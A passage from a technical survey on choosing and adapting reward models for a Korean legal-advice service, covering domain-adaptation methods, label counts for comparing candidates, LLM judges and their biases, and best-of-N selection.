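The team can apply the same idea to its 20 finished candidates without training anything. It would compute each candidate's accuracy on every held-out English subject, then compare the candidates' lowest accuracies as well as their averages. The lowest accuracy is noisier than the average. With 200 pairs per subject and an accuracy near 75%, each subject's estimate has a margin of error of about six points, so the team can spot a candidate that is close to guessing on tax law but cannot separate two that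 differ by a few points.

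## Reward models adapted to a new domain, compared with plain ones

In an experiment close to the Korean team's problem, Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English posts asking for legal advice and tested them in Korean. A plain model was right on 60% of pairs and an adapted one on 68%. But a plain model trained on the English posts and machine translations of them reached 69%, also without Korean annotators. Other work on adapting reward models has a similar weakness, in that the adapted model often beats a basic one but isn't compared with a stronger plain model.

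### How DIAL aligns two domains

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), uses one language model with two small output networks. The reward head produces the score, as in any scalar reward model. The critic head turns the same features into a second number, which DIAL uses to estimate how far apart the source and target features are.

DIAL measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If all source features sit at 0 on a line and all target features at 3, the distance is 3. Unlike importance weights, it remains meaningful when the two distributions do not overlap. An equivalent definition gives the critic something to learn:

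W₁(S, T) = max over f of ( average of f on S − average of f on T )

where f may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Training repeats three updates:

1. The critic changes to widen the gap between its average output on source text and on target text. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
2. The language model changes to narrow that gap while the critic stays fixed.
3. The language model and the reward head change to lower the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled source pairs.

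The language model therefore minimizes

L(θ, φ) + α Ŵ(θ)

where θ is its own parameters, φ is the reward head's, Ŵ is the critic's estimate of the distance, and α is a weight that Wu and Choudhury set to 0.01. With α at zero, this is plain training.

### An error bound that assumes too little

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on target error:

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + (K/2) W₁(S, T)

Error here means the average probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the worse response. K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between inputs. This bound avoids the Ben-David bound's unmeasurable term by assuming that one true reward function determines the better response in both domains.

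That assumption is meant to exclude preference shift, but it doesn't guarantee the bound. Suppose the source responses to a prompt are at 0 and 1 on a line, and annotators prefer the one at 1. The target responses are at 0.01 and 1.01, and annotators prefer the one at 0.01. A single reward function can produce both preferences, because no response occurs in both domains. The reward model r(y) = 4y has a source error of 1.8%, and the domains are 0.01 apart. The bound therefore implies a target error of at most 3.8%, but the actual error is 98.2%.

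The proof goes wrong where it averages over pairs of responses without tracking which one won. A similar bound holds if the distance compares whole pairs with the winner marked, but computing that distance requires target labels. The Korean team would therefore have to assume that pairs with similar features have the same winner in both languages.

### Results in four settings

Wu and Choudhury built all their reward models from Gemma-2b, a small language model. For the cross-lingual tests, they machine-translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums into Korean, Thai and Chinese, keeping the original labels. Each cell gives two pairwise accuracies in percent, first for plain training on English and then for DIAL. The figure in brackets is for plain training on labelled pairs in the target language.

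| Forum | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 60 → 68 (69) | 63 → 66 (66) | 61 → 68 (67) |
| Science questions | 57 → 63 (62) | 62 → 68 (67) | 59 → 62 (62) |
| Simple explanations | 65 → 68 (67) | 63 → 65 (65) | 68 → 67 (68) |

DIAL improved eight of the nine cells. In the ninth, plain training on English already matched training on Chinese labels, so there was nothing to gain.

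The other three settings involve different kinds of change:

- **Clean to noisy.** A language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English to make the source data, and the original posts are the target.
- **Ten labels.** The source is ten labelled safety comparisons, and the target is 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset. This tests learning from few labels, with no change of domain.
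- **Simple to complex.** The source is short fragments of student essays, and the target is whole essays. The measure is the rank correlation between rewards and human grades.

Wu and Choudhury also tested two additions to plain training. One adds a loss for generating the preferred source responses, and the other trains the model to predict the next word of unlabelled target text. Averages for each setting, in percent except for the correlations:

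| Setting | Plain | Plain + source generation | Plain + target text | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual | 62.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Clean to noisy | 67.1 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten labels | 84.5 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Simple to complex | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closed the whole gap between plain training and training on target labels when the target was a translation of the source. It closed about half the gap in the next two settings and only 14% on the essays. On the essays, the simpler source-generation loss had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL, but the difference is well within the variation between seeds, and DIAL had a slightly higher Pearson correlation (0.577 to 0.567). Aligning features seems to help most when the two domains contain the same content in a different form.

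Wu and Choudhury also tested whether DIAL resists shortcuts. Their reward models had to pick the odd item out of five foods, four of them from one category. A model trained on fruit can succeed by learning to pick whatever isn't a fruit, but this doesn't help when the four matching foods are sauces. Across 20 combinations of source and target categories, accuracy averaged 31.8% with plain training and 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing.

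Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which DIAL could still fail. Suppose the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits, and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables. The model can align the features of fruits and vegetables while learning to pick whatever is not a fruit. It would then be perfect on the source and reject the right answer every time on the target. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample for classifiers has the same form. Wu and Choudhury suggest more diverse target data as a remedy, but a team without target labels could not tell whether it had worked.

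### Translating the labelled pairs instead

Wu and Choudhury use "oracle" for models trained on target-language labels, but in the cross-lingual tests those labels are the English ones carried over to the translations. The Korean team could build the same training set by running its English pairs through a translator. Plain training on English and translated pairs together averaged 67.9% over the nine cells, 1.8 points higher than DIAL.

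The comparison may overstate how well translation works, because one system translated both the training pairs and the test pairs. Posts by Korean speakers would contain idioms and legal terms that translated English lacks. DIAL could learn from such posts without labels, while a model trained only on translations would never see them. Wu and Choudhury did not test on text originally written in Korean, so it is unclear which method would do better on it. Neither method would learn anything about Korean law from English labels.

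### How DIAL's settings and checkpoints were chosen

DIAL has several settings that plain training lacks, including α, the strength of the slope penalty and the number of critic updates per step. Wu and Choudhury give the values they used but do not explain how they arrived at them. They also describe three changes that made adapted training more stable:

| Experiment | Change for DIAL | Tried on the plain model? |
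|---|---|---|
| Clean to noisy | Weight decay of 0.01 | Yes, with no improvement |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning rate halved every five epochs | Yes, with no improvement |
| Ten labels | Learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.00005 | Not stated |

DIAL gained the most accuracy in the setting shown in the last row. A lower learning rate might also have helped a plain model that was training repeatedly on the same ten examples.

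In three of the settings, including the cross-lingual one, Wu and Choudhury evaluated their models every 1,000 steps and at the end of each epoch, but they don't say how they chose which checkpoint to report. They could have reported the last checkpoint, the one that did best on held-out source pairs, or the one that did best on target labels. The Korean team could not use the third rule. That rule would also slightly favour DIAL, because DIAL takes fewer source pairs per step and so appears to have about 15 evaluations on the legal data, compared with about nine for plain training. It is also unclear whether the correlations reported for the essays come from the validation set or a separate test set.

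This means a team that had to choose α and the checkpoint without labels may not get the same gains, though it doesn't show that target labels influenced the results. In Ericsson and colleagues' tests, DANN, which works in a similar way, lost most of its possible gain when their top-ranked validator was used to choose the model.

### Widening the differences between scores

As reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses, the reward model starts to give them nearly equal scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, treat a new domain as a case of the same problem. They sample k responses to a prompt from the policy and measure how much the rewards differ:

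J = (2/k²) Σ_{i<j} σ( |r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)| )

Each training step temporarily moves the reward model's parameters by a step size η in the direction that raises J, computes the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss L there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This is roughly equivalent to adding η ∇L · ∇J to L. The extra term steers training towards parameters for which learning the source preferences also spreads out the scores of the new responses.

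But a wide spread does not mean the ranking is right. Like entropy, J improves when all rewards are scaled up and does not change when they are all reversed. Dou and colleagues show that MetaRM spreads out the scores on new responses and keeps its accuracy on source pairs, but they do not report its pairwise accuracy in the new domain.

The evaluation compares policies the method produces with policies from ordinary PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On two datasets unlike the reward model's training data, the method's policies won 39% and 40% of the time and lost 18% and 26%, with the rest ties. With 100 prompts per comparison, the smaller lead of 14 points has a margin of error of about 16 points.

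Dou and colleagues' main experiments stayed within one domain and alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy. Win rates peaked in the third or fourth round and then fell, and the final comparisons use the best round. A later version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, also tests three values of η and finds average win rates within two points of the main results. The number of rounds matters much more. On helpfulness data, the win rate against the starting model rose from 39% in the first round to 73% in the third. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they need GPT-4 or human evaluation to know when to stop, so a team without either could not choose the best round in the same way.

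### Training for the worst nearby mixture

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use no target data. They train the reward model to do well on the least favourable distribution D near the source S:

minimize over r: max L_D(r), over all D with TV(D, S) ≤ ρ

L_D is the Bradley–Terry loss on D. The total variation distance, TV, is the share of probability that has to move to turn S into D, so the radius ρ sets how large a shift the training covers.

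The algorithm reweights the training pairs in each batch. In a batch of 16 with ρ at 0.2, the pair with the highest loss goes from 6.25% of the total weight to 26.25%, and the extra weight comes from the easiest pairs. This focuses training on hard pairs, but a pair can also have a high loss because an annotator mislabelled it. Like importance weighting, the algorithm cannot make English pairs represent Korean ones.

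Average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent (the Gemma figures are means of five runs, with standard errors):

| Base model | Plain | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 69.1 |

Mandal and colleagues call 0.2 "the optimal choice" based on the Gemma results. They identified the best radius on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, and they describe no separate validation set. Their published results for every radius show that the choice made little difference. With Gemma, a radius of 0.2 beats plain training by 0.6 points, which is about as large as the standard error of that lead. With Mistral, plain training beats every radius. They also tried three versions of the training data and tested the Gemma models on two other benchmarks.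 A radius of 0.2 raised accuracy in three of those six comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

A single run can be misleading. With ρ at 0.4, the Gemma reward model scored 74.6% in one run, higher than any Gemma average in the table, but its mean over five runs was 61.0%. Mandal and colleagues took their other reward-model settings from earlier work without tuning them, so they did not tune the plain model either.

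### Pretraining on responses without labels

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a generative reward model that reads a prompt with two responses and answers "A" or "B". Before it receives any labels, it learns to write both responses from the prompt alone. The aim is to teach it how responses to the same prompt can differ. Wang and colleagues then fine-tune it on preference labels with label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If m is the model's log-odds in favour of the preferred response, the loss on a pair is

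−log σ(m) + 0.1m

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalizes large margins, so the loss is lowest when the model is 90% confident.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 pairs. Accuracy in percent:

| Training | Source test set | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
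| Plain generative model | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Generative, some parameters frozen | 65.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Generative, label smoothing only | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

GRAM beat the plain scalar model by 11 points on RewardBench, but more than half of that gain came from switching to a plain generative model. A team choosing between the two plain models by source accuracy would have picked the scalar one and scored 5.9 points lower on RewardBench. Most of the rest of GRAM's gain came from the unlabelled stage, since label smoothing alone added only 0.7 points. The unlabelled stage gave GRAM an extra pass over response pairs from the source dataset with the labels removed, so the table shows better use of source data rather than adaptation to a target domain.

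In another experiment, which did use target text, Wang and colleagues pretrained one model on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries and another on general responses with the summaries filtered out. After both had trained on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, the first was 74.7% accurate on summaries and the second 67.4%. Unlabelled target text helped here, but the experiment does not show what it would add without the target labels.

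### Creating preferences in the target domain

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that pseudo-labels helped most. They had a larger language model, the teacher, answer each target prompt, and labelled its answer as better than the one already in the dataset without checking whether it was. They measured the quality of the trained policies, not the pairwise accuracy of reward models, so the study is only indirect evidence for the Korean team.

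In one test, Karouzos and colleagues moved a Llama model from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the model's news summary to the reference summary. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

| Training data | Fine-tuning on example answers | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
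| Pseudo-labels for Reddit posts | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Pseudo-labels for news articles | 83.4% | 78.5% |

Policies trained against a reward model can also benefit from domain adaptation. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the win rate rose from 58.8% to 80.2% when pseudo-labelled news replaced Reddit data in both fine-tuning and reward-model training.

This test partly measures what the pseudo-labels train the reward model to prefer. The training pairs rank the teacher's answer above the reference, and the win rate is how often the policy beats a reference. But the pseudo-labels for Reddit posts also rank the teacher's answer above the reference, and they helped much less, so most of the gain must come from using target prompts.

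Pseudo-labels also made the summaries much more alike. A measure of variation in meaning fell from 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit data to between 0.07 and 0.08 with pseudo-labels and methods such as DPO. GRPO kept more variety, at 0.25. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human references. Because the teacher wrote every preferred response, a reward model trained on pseudo-labelled pairs could similarly fit the labels by recognizing the teacher's style instead of judging quality.

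### Whether adaptation beats careful plain training

The published results do not establish that an adapted reward model beats a well-tuned plain one. DIAL has the strongest evidence, with consistent gains over training on source data alone, but Wu and Choudhury report no systematic search over the plain model's settings. In their cross-lingual tests, plain training with translated pairs did better than DIAL. The robust method's gains are too small and inconsistent to show that it helps, and MetaRM has no reported accuracy on target pairs.

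The Korean team therefore has good reason to include a DIAL model among its 20 candidates, but no reason to prefer it in advance. It should also include plain scalar and generative models trained on both the English pairs and their Korean translations, and tune them as much as the DIAL model.

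## What a few labels or an AI judge can add

A few hundred labels from the target domain can settle a choice between reward models when no amount of unlabelled text would. For the Korean team, this means paying a lawyer to mark the better response in some of its pairs. The team can get by with fewer labels if it chooses the pairs carefully, and an LLM judge may be able to do some of the labelling. The label counts below follow from standard statistics and apply directly to reward models. But the tests of methods for choosing which examples to label used image and text classifiers, and much of the work on judges is about ranking language models.

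### How many labels separate two candidates

Only the pairs on which two candidates disagree can separate them. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the Korean pairs and the better one is 4 points more accurate, which means that it wins 60% of the disputed pairs. The lawyer's verdicts on those pairs then resemble tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the team has to show that the coin is not fair. If the better candidate wins a share q, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with

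n = ( ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)) ) / (q − 0.5) )²

labels. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. With q at 0.6, the answer is 194. A lawyer who labelled randomly drawn pairs would need about 970, since four in five would be pairs on which the candidates agree.

| Accuracy gap | Disputed pairs won by the better candidate | Labels to pick it with 90% probability | Labels to detect the difference | Labels per comparison with 20 candidates |
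|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 60% | 41 | 194 | about 500 |
| 2 points | 55% | 163 | 783 | about 2,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The third column is for a team that deploys whichever candidate wins more of the labelled pairs. The team has to deploy something, so it may not need proof that the winner is better. With 41 labels, it already has good odds of picking the better candidate.

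Comparing every two of 20 candidates takes 190 tests. To keep the risk of any false finding at 5%, each test has to use a significance level of 5%/190, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.65. The tests can share labels, since one label counts in every comparison between candidates that disagree on that response pair, so the number of labels needed does not multiply by 190. If any two candidates disagree on 20% of response pairs, 2,500 random pairs give each comparison about 500 disputed ones, and the lawyer can skip the pairs on which all 20 candidates agree. If a team only wants a 90% chance of picking the best candidate, roughly 800 random pairs are enough when every rival is 4 points behind.

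These counts assume that the lawyer is always right. In the Chinese legal data of Huang and colleagues, annotators agreed about 80% of the time, which is close to the rate expected if each erred on 10% of pairs. With that much noise, a candidate that is right on 60% of disputed pairs appears to be right on 58%, and the number of labels needed rises from 194 to about 305.

### Letting the candidates pick the next pair to label

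Some disputed pairs are more useful than others. A pair that splits the two leading candidates helps to decide between them, while a pair that splits only the weakest ones hardly matters. Active model selection uses the candidates' own predictions to decide which label to request next. CODA, the method that Kay and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this in four steps:

1. Add up the candidates' class probabilities for each example and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label. Each candidate starts with a table of how often it gives each verdict for each provisional class, blended with a neutral table that is the same for all candidates. This is the consensus prior.
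2. From these tables, compute the probability P that each candidate is the most accurate.
3. For every unlabelled example x, work out how P would change under each possible label c, and how likely each label is. The expected information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of P:

   EIG(x) = H(P) − Σ_c π(c | x) H(P_c)

4. Ask the expert to label the example with the largest gain, update every candidate's table, and return to step 2.

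On 26 classification tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Kay and colleagues also compared CODA with five other ways of choosing which examples to label. For each method, they measured regret, the gap between the selected model and the best one, after each of the first 100 labels and added up the results. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of the 26 tasks.

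Preference pairs have only two possible verdicts, and there CODA's record is weaker. It was best on 14 of the 18 tasks with more than two classes, but on only four of the eight with two. Averaging Kay and colleagues' figures over those eight tasks gives these regrets, in percentage points:

| How the labels were chosen | After 50 labels | After 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 | 1.0 |
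| Where the candidates disagree most | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| ModelSelector | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| CODA | 0.6 | 7.5 |

(ModelSelector is an earlier method that multiplies a candidate's probability of being the best by a fixed factor each time the candidate gets a label right.)

With no labels, CODA's consensus prior had an average regret of 5.6 points on these tasks, so even 50 random labels removed about two thirds of that regret. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the labels came from the same examples used to measure regret. One task had only 277 examples, so 100 labels covered more than a third of them.

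Almost all of CODA's 7.5 points come from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Its regret there rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels to 56 after 100 because it switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. Kay and colleagues attribute this to models biased towards one class and to very unequal classes, which CODA took to be more balanced than they were. Showing preference pairs in random order balances the classes, so reward models should not cause this particular failure. Without CoLA, CODA's average regret after 100 labels is 0.6 points, against 0.7 for random labels, so its advantage is mainly in the first few dozen labels.

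The same benchmark compares selectors that use no labels. Their regrets on the 12 image transfers of DomainNet126, and on two datasets with real-world shifts, were:

| Selector | DomainNet126, average | Tumour images (two classes) | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 2.4 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Deep embedded validation | 17.5 | – | – |
| Entropy | 4.4 | – | – |
| Batch nuclear norm | 4.9 | – | – |
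| Ensemble-based validation | 2.0 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| CODA's consensus prior | 1.1 | 11.3 | 6.1 |

Consensus did better than source accuracy on most of the DomainNet126 transfers and on the wildlife photographs, but it lost more than twice as much on the tumour images. Kay and colleagues left out two datasets on which source validation had a regret of only 0.1 points, because labels could add almost nothing there. Including them would have made source validation look better. If a team lost 10 points by using one of these selectors, it could probably detect the loss with 50 labels.

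### A language model in place of the lawyer

An LLM judge can label thousands of pairs at little cost. But the pairwise judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) can declare a tie, and a tied pair would not help tell two candidate reward models apart.

Using these labels to choose between candidates assumes that the judge's mistakes do not favour either one. Suppose the judge is right on a share j of disputed pairs, whichever candidate is right. The better candidate's apparent share of wins, q′, then satisfies

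2q′ − 1 = (2q − 1)(2j − 1)

If j is 80%, a true share of 60% is measured as 56%. The order is still correct, and the team can make up for the noise by having the judge label about 540 disputed pairs instead of 194.

More labels do not help if the judge shares a bias with one of the candidates. Suppose candidate 2 and the judge both favour long answers. On 1,000 disputed pairs, the verdicts might be:

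| Lawyers prefer the choice of | Pairs | Judge sides with candidate 1 | Judge sides with candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Candidate 2 | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The judge is right on 72% of these pairs but picks the wrong candidate. If it is right on 90% of the pairs the candidates agree on, its overall accuracy is 86.4%, about the same as the best LLM judge on *LegalRewardBench*. This risk is greatest when a candidate learned from labels the judge wrote, or when the candidate and the judge come from the same language model.

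*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge weaker than the candidates can reverse their order even if it favours no style. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs, and candidates A and B are right on all of those plus a further 5% and 10% of all pairs, respectively. Wherever the judge is wrong, a candidate that is right disagrees with it and loses credit. The judge therefore gives A 95% and B 90%, when their true accuracies are 85% and 90%. The paper also shows that if a judge agrees with the true scores on a share r of cases, then without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models whose accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 26 percentage points when r is 87%.

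Dorner and colleagues list several known biases of LLM judges, including favouring their own outputs, longer outputs and lists. Judges are also sensitive to the order of the responses. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that when the two responses in pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench were swapped, reward models gave the same verdict 99% to 100% of the time, while LLM judges ranged from 40% to 85%.

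Those judges are now old, and newer ones resist some biases well. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 0.95 on three of seven types of bias without special instructions. The most broadly effective remedy was to have the judge criticize its first verdict for a named bias and then decide again.

Removing a preference for length can also do damage. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helps only when the human standard does not itself favour length. On a set of machine-written summaries where human scores rose with length, the judge recovered a 0.52 share of the best summaries without the correction and 0.43 with it. The Korean team would need labels to learn whether Korean lawyers prefer longer answers, and therefore whether to apply such a correction.

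### Screening and weighting a panel of judges

The team could consult several judges and give more weight to the better ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the weights from the verdicts alone. They assume that judge k prefers a response from language model i to one from model j with probability

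σ( γₖ (sᵢ − sⱼ) )

where s is the quality of a language model and γₖ measures how sharply the judge separates good models from bad ones. A judge with γ near zero is almost guessing and has little influence on the estimates. On Chatbot Arena data, with ten judges and 20 language models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human one, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally.

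γ measures how closely a judge follows the ranking that the panel's verdicts imply, and Xu and colleagues state that it does not measure correctness. The model also assumes that judges err independently, so the weights, like agreement between reward models, can favour a bias that most of the panel shares. Ranking 20 language models is also easier than judging single answers, because errors on individual prompts can average out.

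DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use unlabelled checks only to decide which judges are worth an expert's time. They tested three local and two commercial judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Their procedure checks for missing or constant scores, compares each local judge with the commercial ones, and tests whether judges favour their own model family and whether the final choice depends on the judge. Using it, they found that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge noticed.

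A local judge passes the comparison stage if, on at least four of seven measures, its agreement with the commercial judges is statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. Two of the three local judges met this standard on six measures. The rule is easier to pass with less data, because wide error margins hide real differences. DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out the last stage, which compares the judges with human experts.

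Once the team has some target labels, it can learn how far to trust each judge. Li argues that it should then keep the weak judges too. Suppose one judge is right on 70% of pairs and another on 30%. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine them gives each verdict a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. The weights are 0.85 and −0.85, so the second judge is as informative as the first once the team reverses its verdicts. More generally, for a panel T that contains a smaller panel S,

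H(Y | verdicts of T) ≤ H(Y | verdicts of S)

where Y is the correct answer and H is the uncertainty that remains about it. An extra judge can never increase this uncertainty, provided that the team knows exactly what each combination of verdicts implies. With 38 judges and 200 labels it would know this only roughly, because each judge's accuracy would have a margin of error of about six points.

In Li's experiments on four benchmarks, full panels of 38 to 174 LLM judges and reward models gave better probabilities than their five most accurate members, once both were calibrated on labelled pairs. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. But calibration also raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1% to 99.9%, which is hard to believe because the calibrator receives only the panel's combined probability and should not be able to correct a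 quarter of the verdicts. Most likely, the data always coded the correct response the same way and the calibrator learned that coding. If so, the measured gains are weak evidence about real preference pairs, although the inequality still holds.

Before calibration, the top five judges on JudgeBench were right on 79.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. A team that has labels should test both the best judges alone and the full panel on pairs it did not use to fit the weights.

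### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge labels with a few human ones and removes the judge's bias from the average. For each disputed pair, let s be 1 if the lawyer sides with candidate 1 and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the same for the judge. The judge labels all the pairs, and the lawyer labels n of them, chosen at random. With N pairs that only the judge labelled, the estimate of q is

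q̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the judge-only pairs. The second runs over the lawyer's pairs and measures how far the judge is off.

Suppose the judge that favours long answers sides with candidate 1 on 40% of 2,000 pairs. On a further 200 pairs, the judge sides with candidate 1 on 42%, while the lawyer does so on 60%. The corrected estimate is 40% + (60% − 42%) = 58%, so the team picks candidate 1. It would have picked candidate 2 using the judge alone. The correction is right on average whatever the judge's biases, but it requires a random sample of pairs, so the team cannot simply reuse labels that CODA requested.

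*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the 1,000-pair example, the judge is right on 60% of the pairs that candidate 1 should win and on 90% of those that candidate 2 should win. A team that knows these rates can correct the judge's 40% to the true share, (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 60%. Rates measured on English pairs may be wrong for Korean ones, so this approach also needs target labels or reliable bounds on the rates.

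### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Removing the bias does not by itself make the estimate more precise. With this judge, the 58% has a margin of error of about 7.1 points, while the lawyer's 200 labels alone give 60% with a margin of 6.8. The remedy is to average the two estimates, with a weight λ on the corrected one. The best value is

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ( (1 + n/N) Var(s̃) )

which is 0.45 here. The combined estimate is 59.1%, and its margin of 6.0 points is what about 260 lawyer's labels would give alone.

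Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when the labelled examples are a random sample. However many labels the judge provides, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. In the example ρ is 0.5, so 200 labels can never be worth more than 267. For a judge that favours neither candidate, the formula gives the approximate number of lawyer's labels needed to detect the 4-point gap:

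| Judge's accuracy on disputed pairs | ρ² | Lawyer's labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 194 |
| 72% | 0.19 | 158 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 126 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 72 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 38 |

Only the judge's accuracy on disputed pairs matters, and those pairs may be harder than the rest. High overall agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful. If a candidate is right on 90% of pairs and a judge approves 90% of its choices at random, the judge's approval matches the truth 82% of the time, but ρ is zero and the judge's labels are useless.

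Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible reduction stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor still did not reach two when the judge evaluated a stronger model.

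If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit on the factor rises to 2/ε. This may apply to the Korean team, whose candidates are probably weaker than the best general models. On *LegalRewardBench*, the best LLM judge was wrong on about 13% of pairs and the best scalar reward model on about 22%. For measuring that reward model's accuracy, the limit would be near 3.3. But a judge that much better than every candidate is also a better reward model, so the team would need the candidates only if the judge is too slow or too expensive to score every response.

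## Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Even if a lawyer labels enough Korean pairs to show which of the 20 candidates has the highest pairwise accuracy, that candidate may be a poor choice for training the Korean service's language model or for picking among its answers. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how much higher the better response scores, or which of several responses scores highest. It also doesn't cover responses that the policy will write only after training has changed it. Most of the evidence on these gaps comes from reward models and the rest from LLM judges, and almost all of it is in English.

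### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling uses only the top of a ranking. Suppose a tenant's question has four possible answers, and lawyers rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. Three reward models rank them differently:

| Reward model's ranking | Pairs in the right order | Pairwise accuracy | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 83% | B |
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 83% | A |
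| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 50% | A |

If each model made the same mistakes on every prompt, the last one would be no better than guessing at ranking pairs, but best-of-4 sampling with it would always return the best answer. Best-of-4 sampling with the first model would never return the best answer.

Measures that pool many prompts can be even more misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all prompts, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing its top-scored response for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The chosen response was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

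The judge was better at identifying which prompts tended to have good answers than at separating the answers to a single prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. It also used only about 20 scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties, but they can also have trouble separating answers of similar quality.

Easy pairs can hide that weakness. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the judge's accuracy on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. The Korean team should therefore label pairs of responses from its own language model, since the reward model will have to separate those responses.

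### What RewardBench 2 predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark closer to best-of-N sampling. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among right answers. The final score weights all six domains equally.

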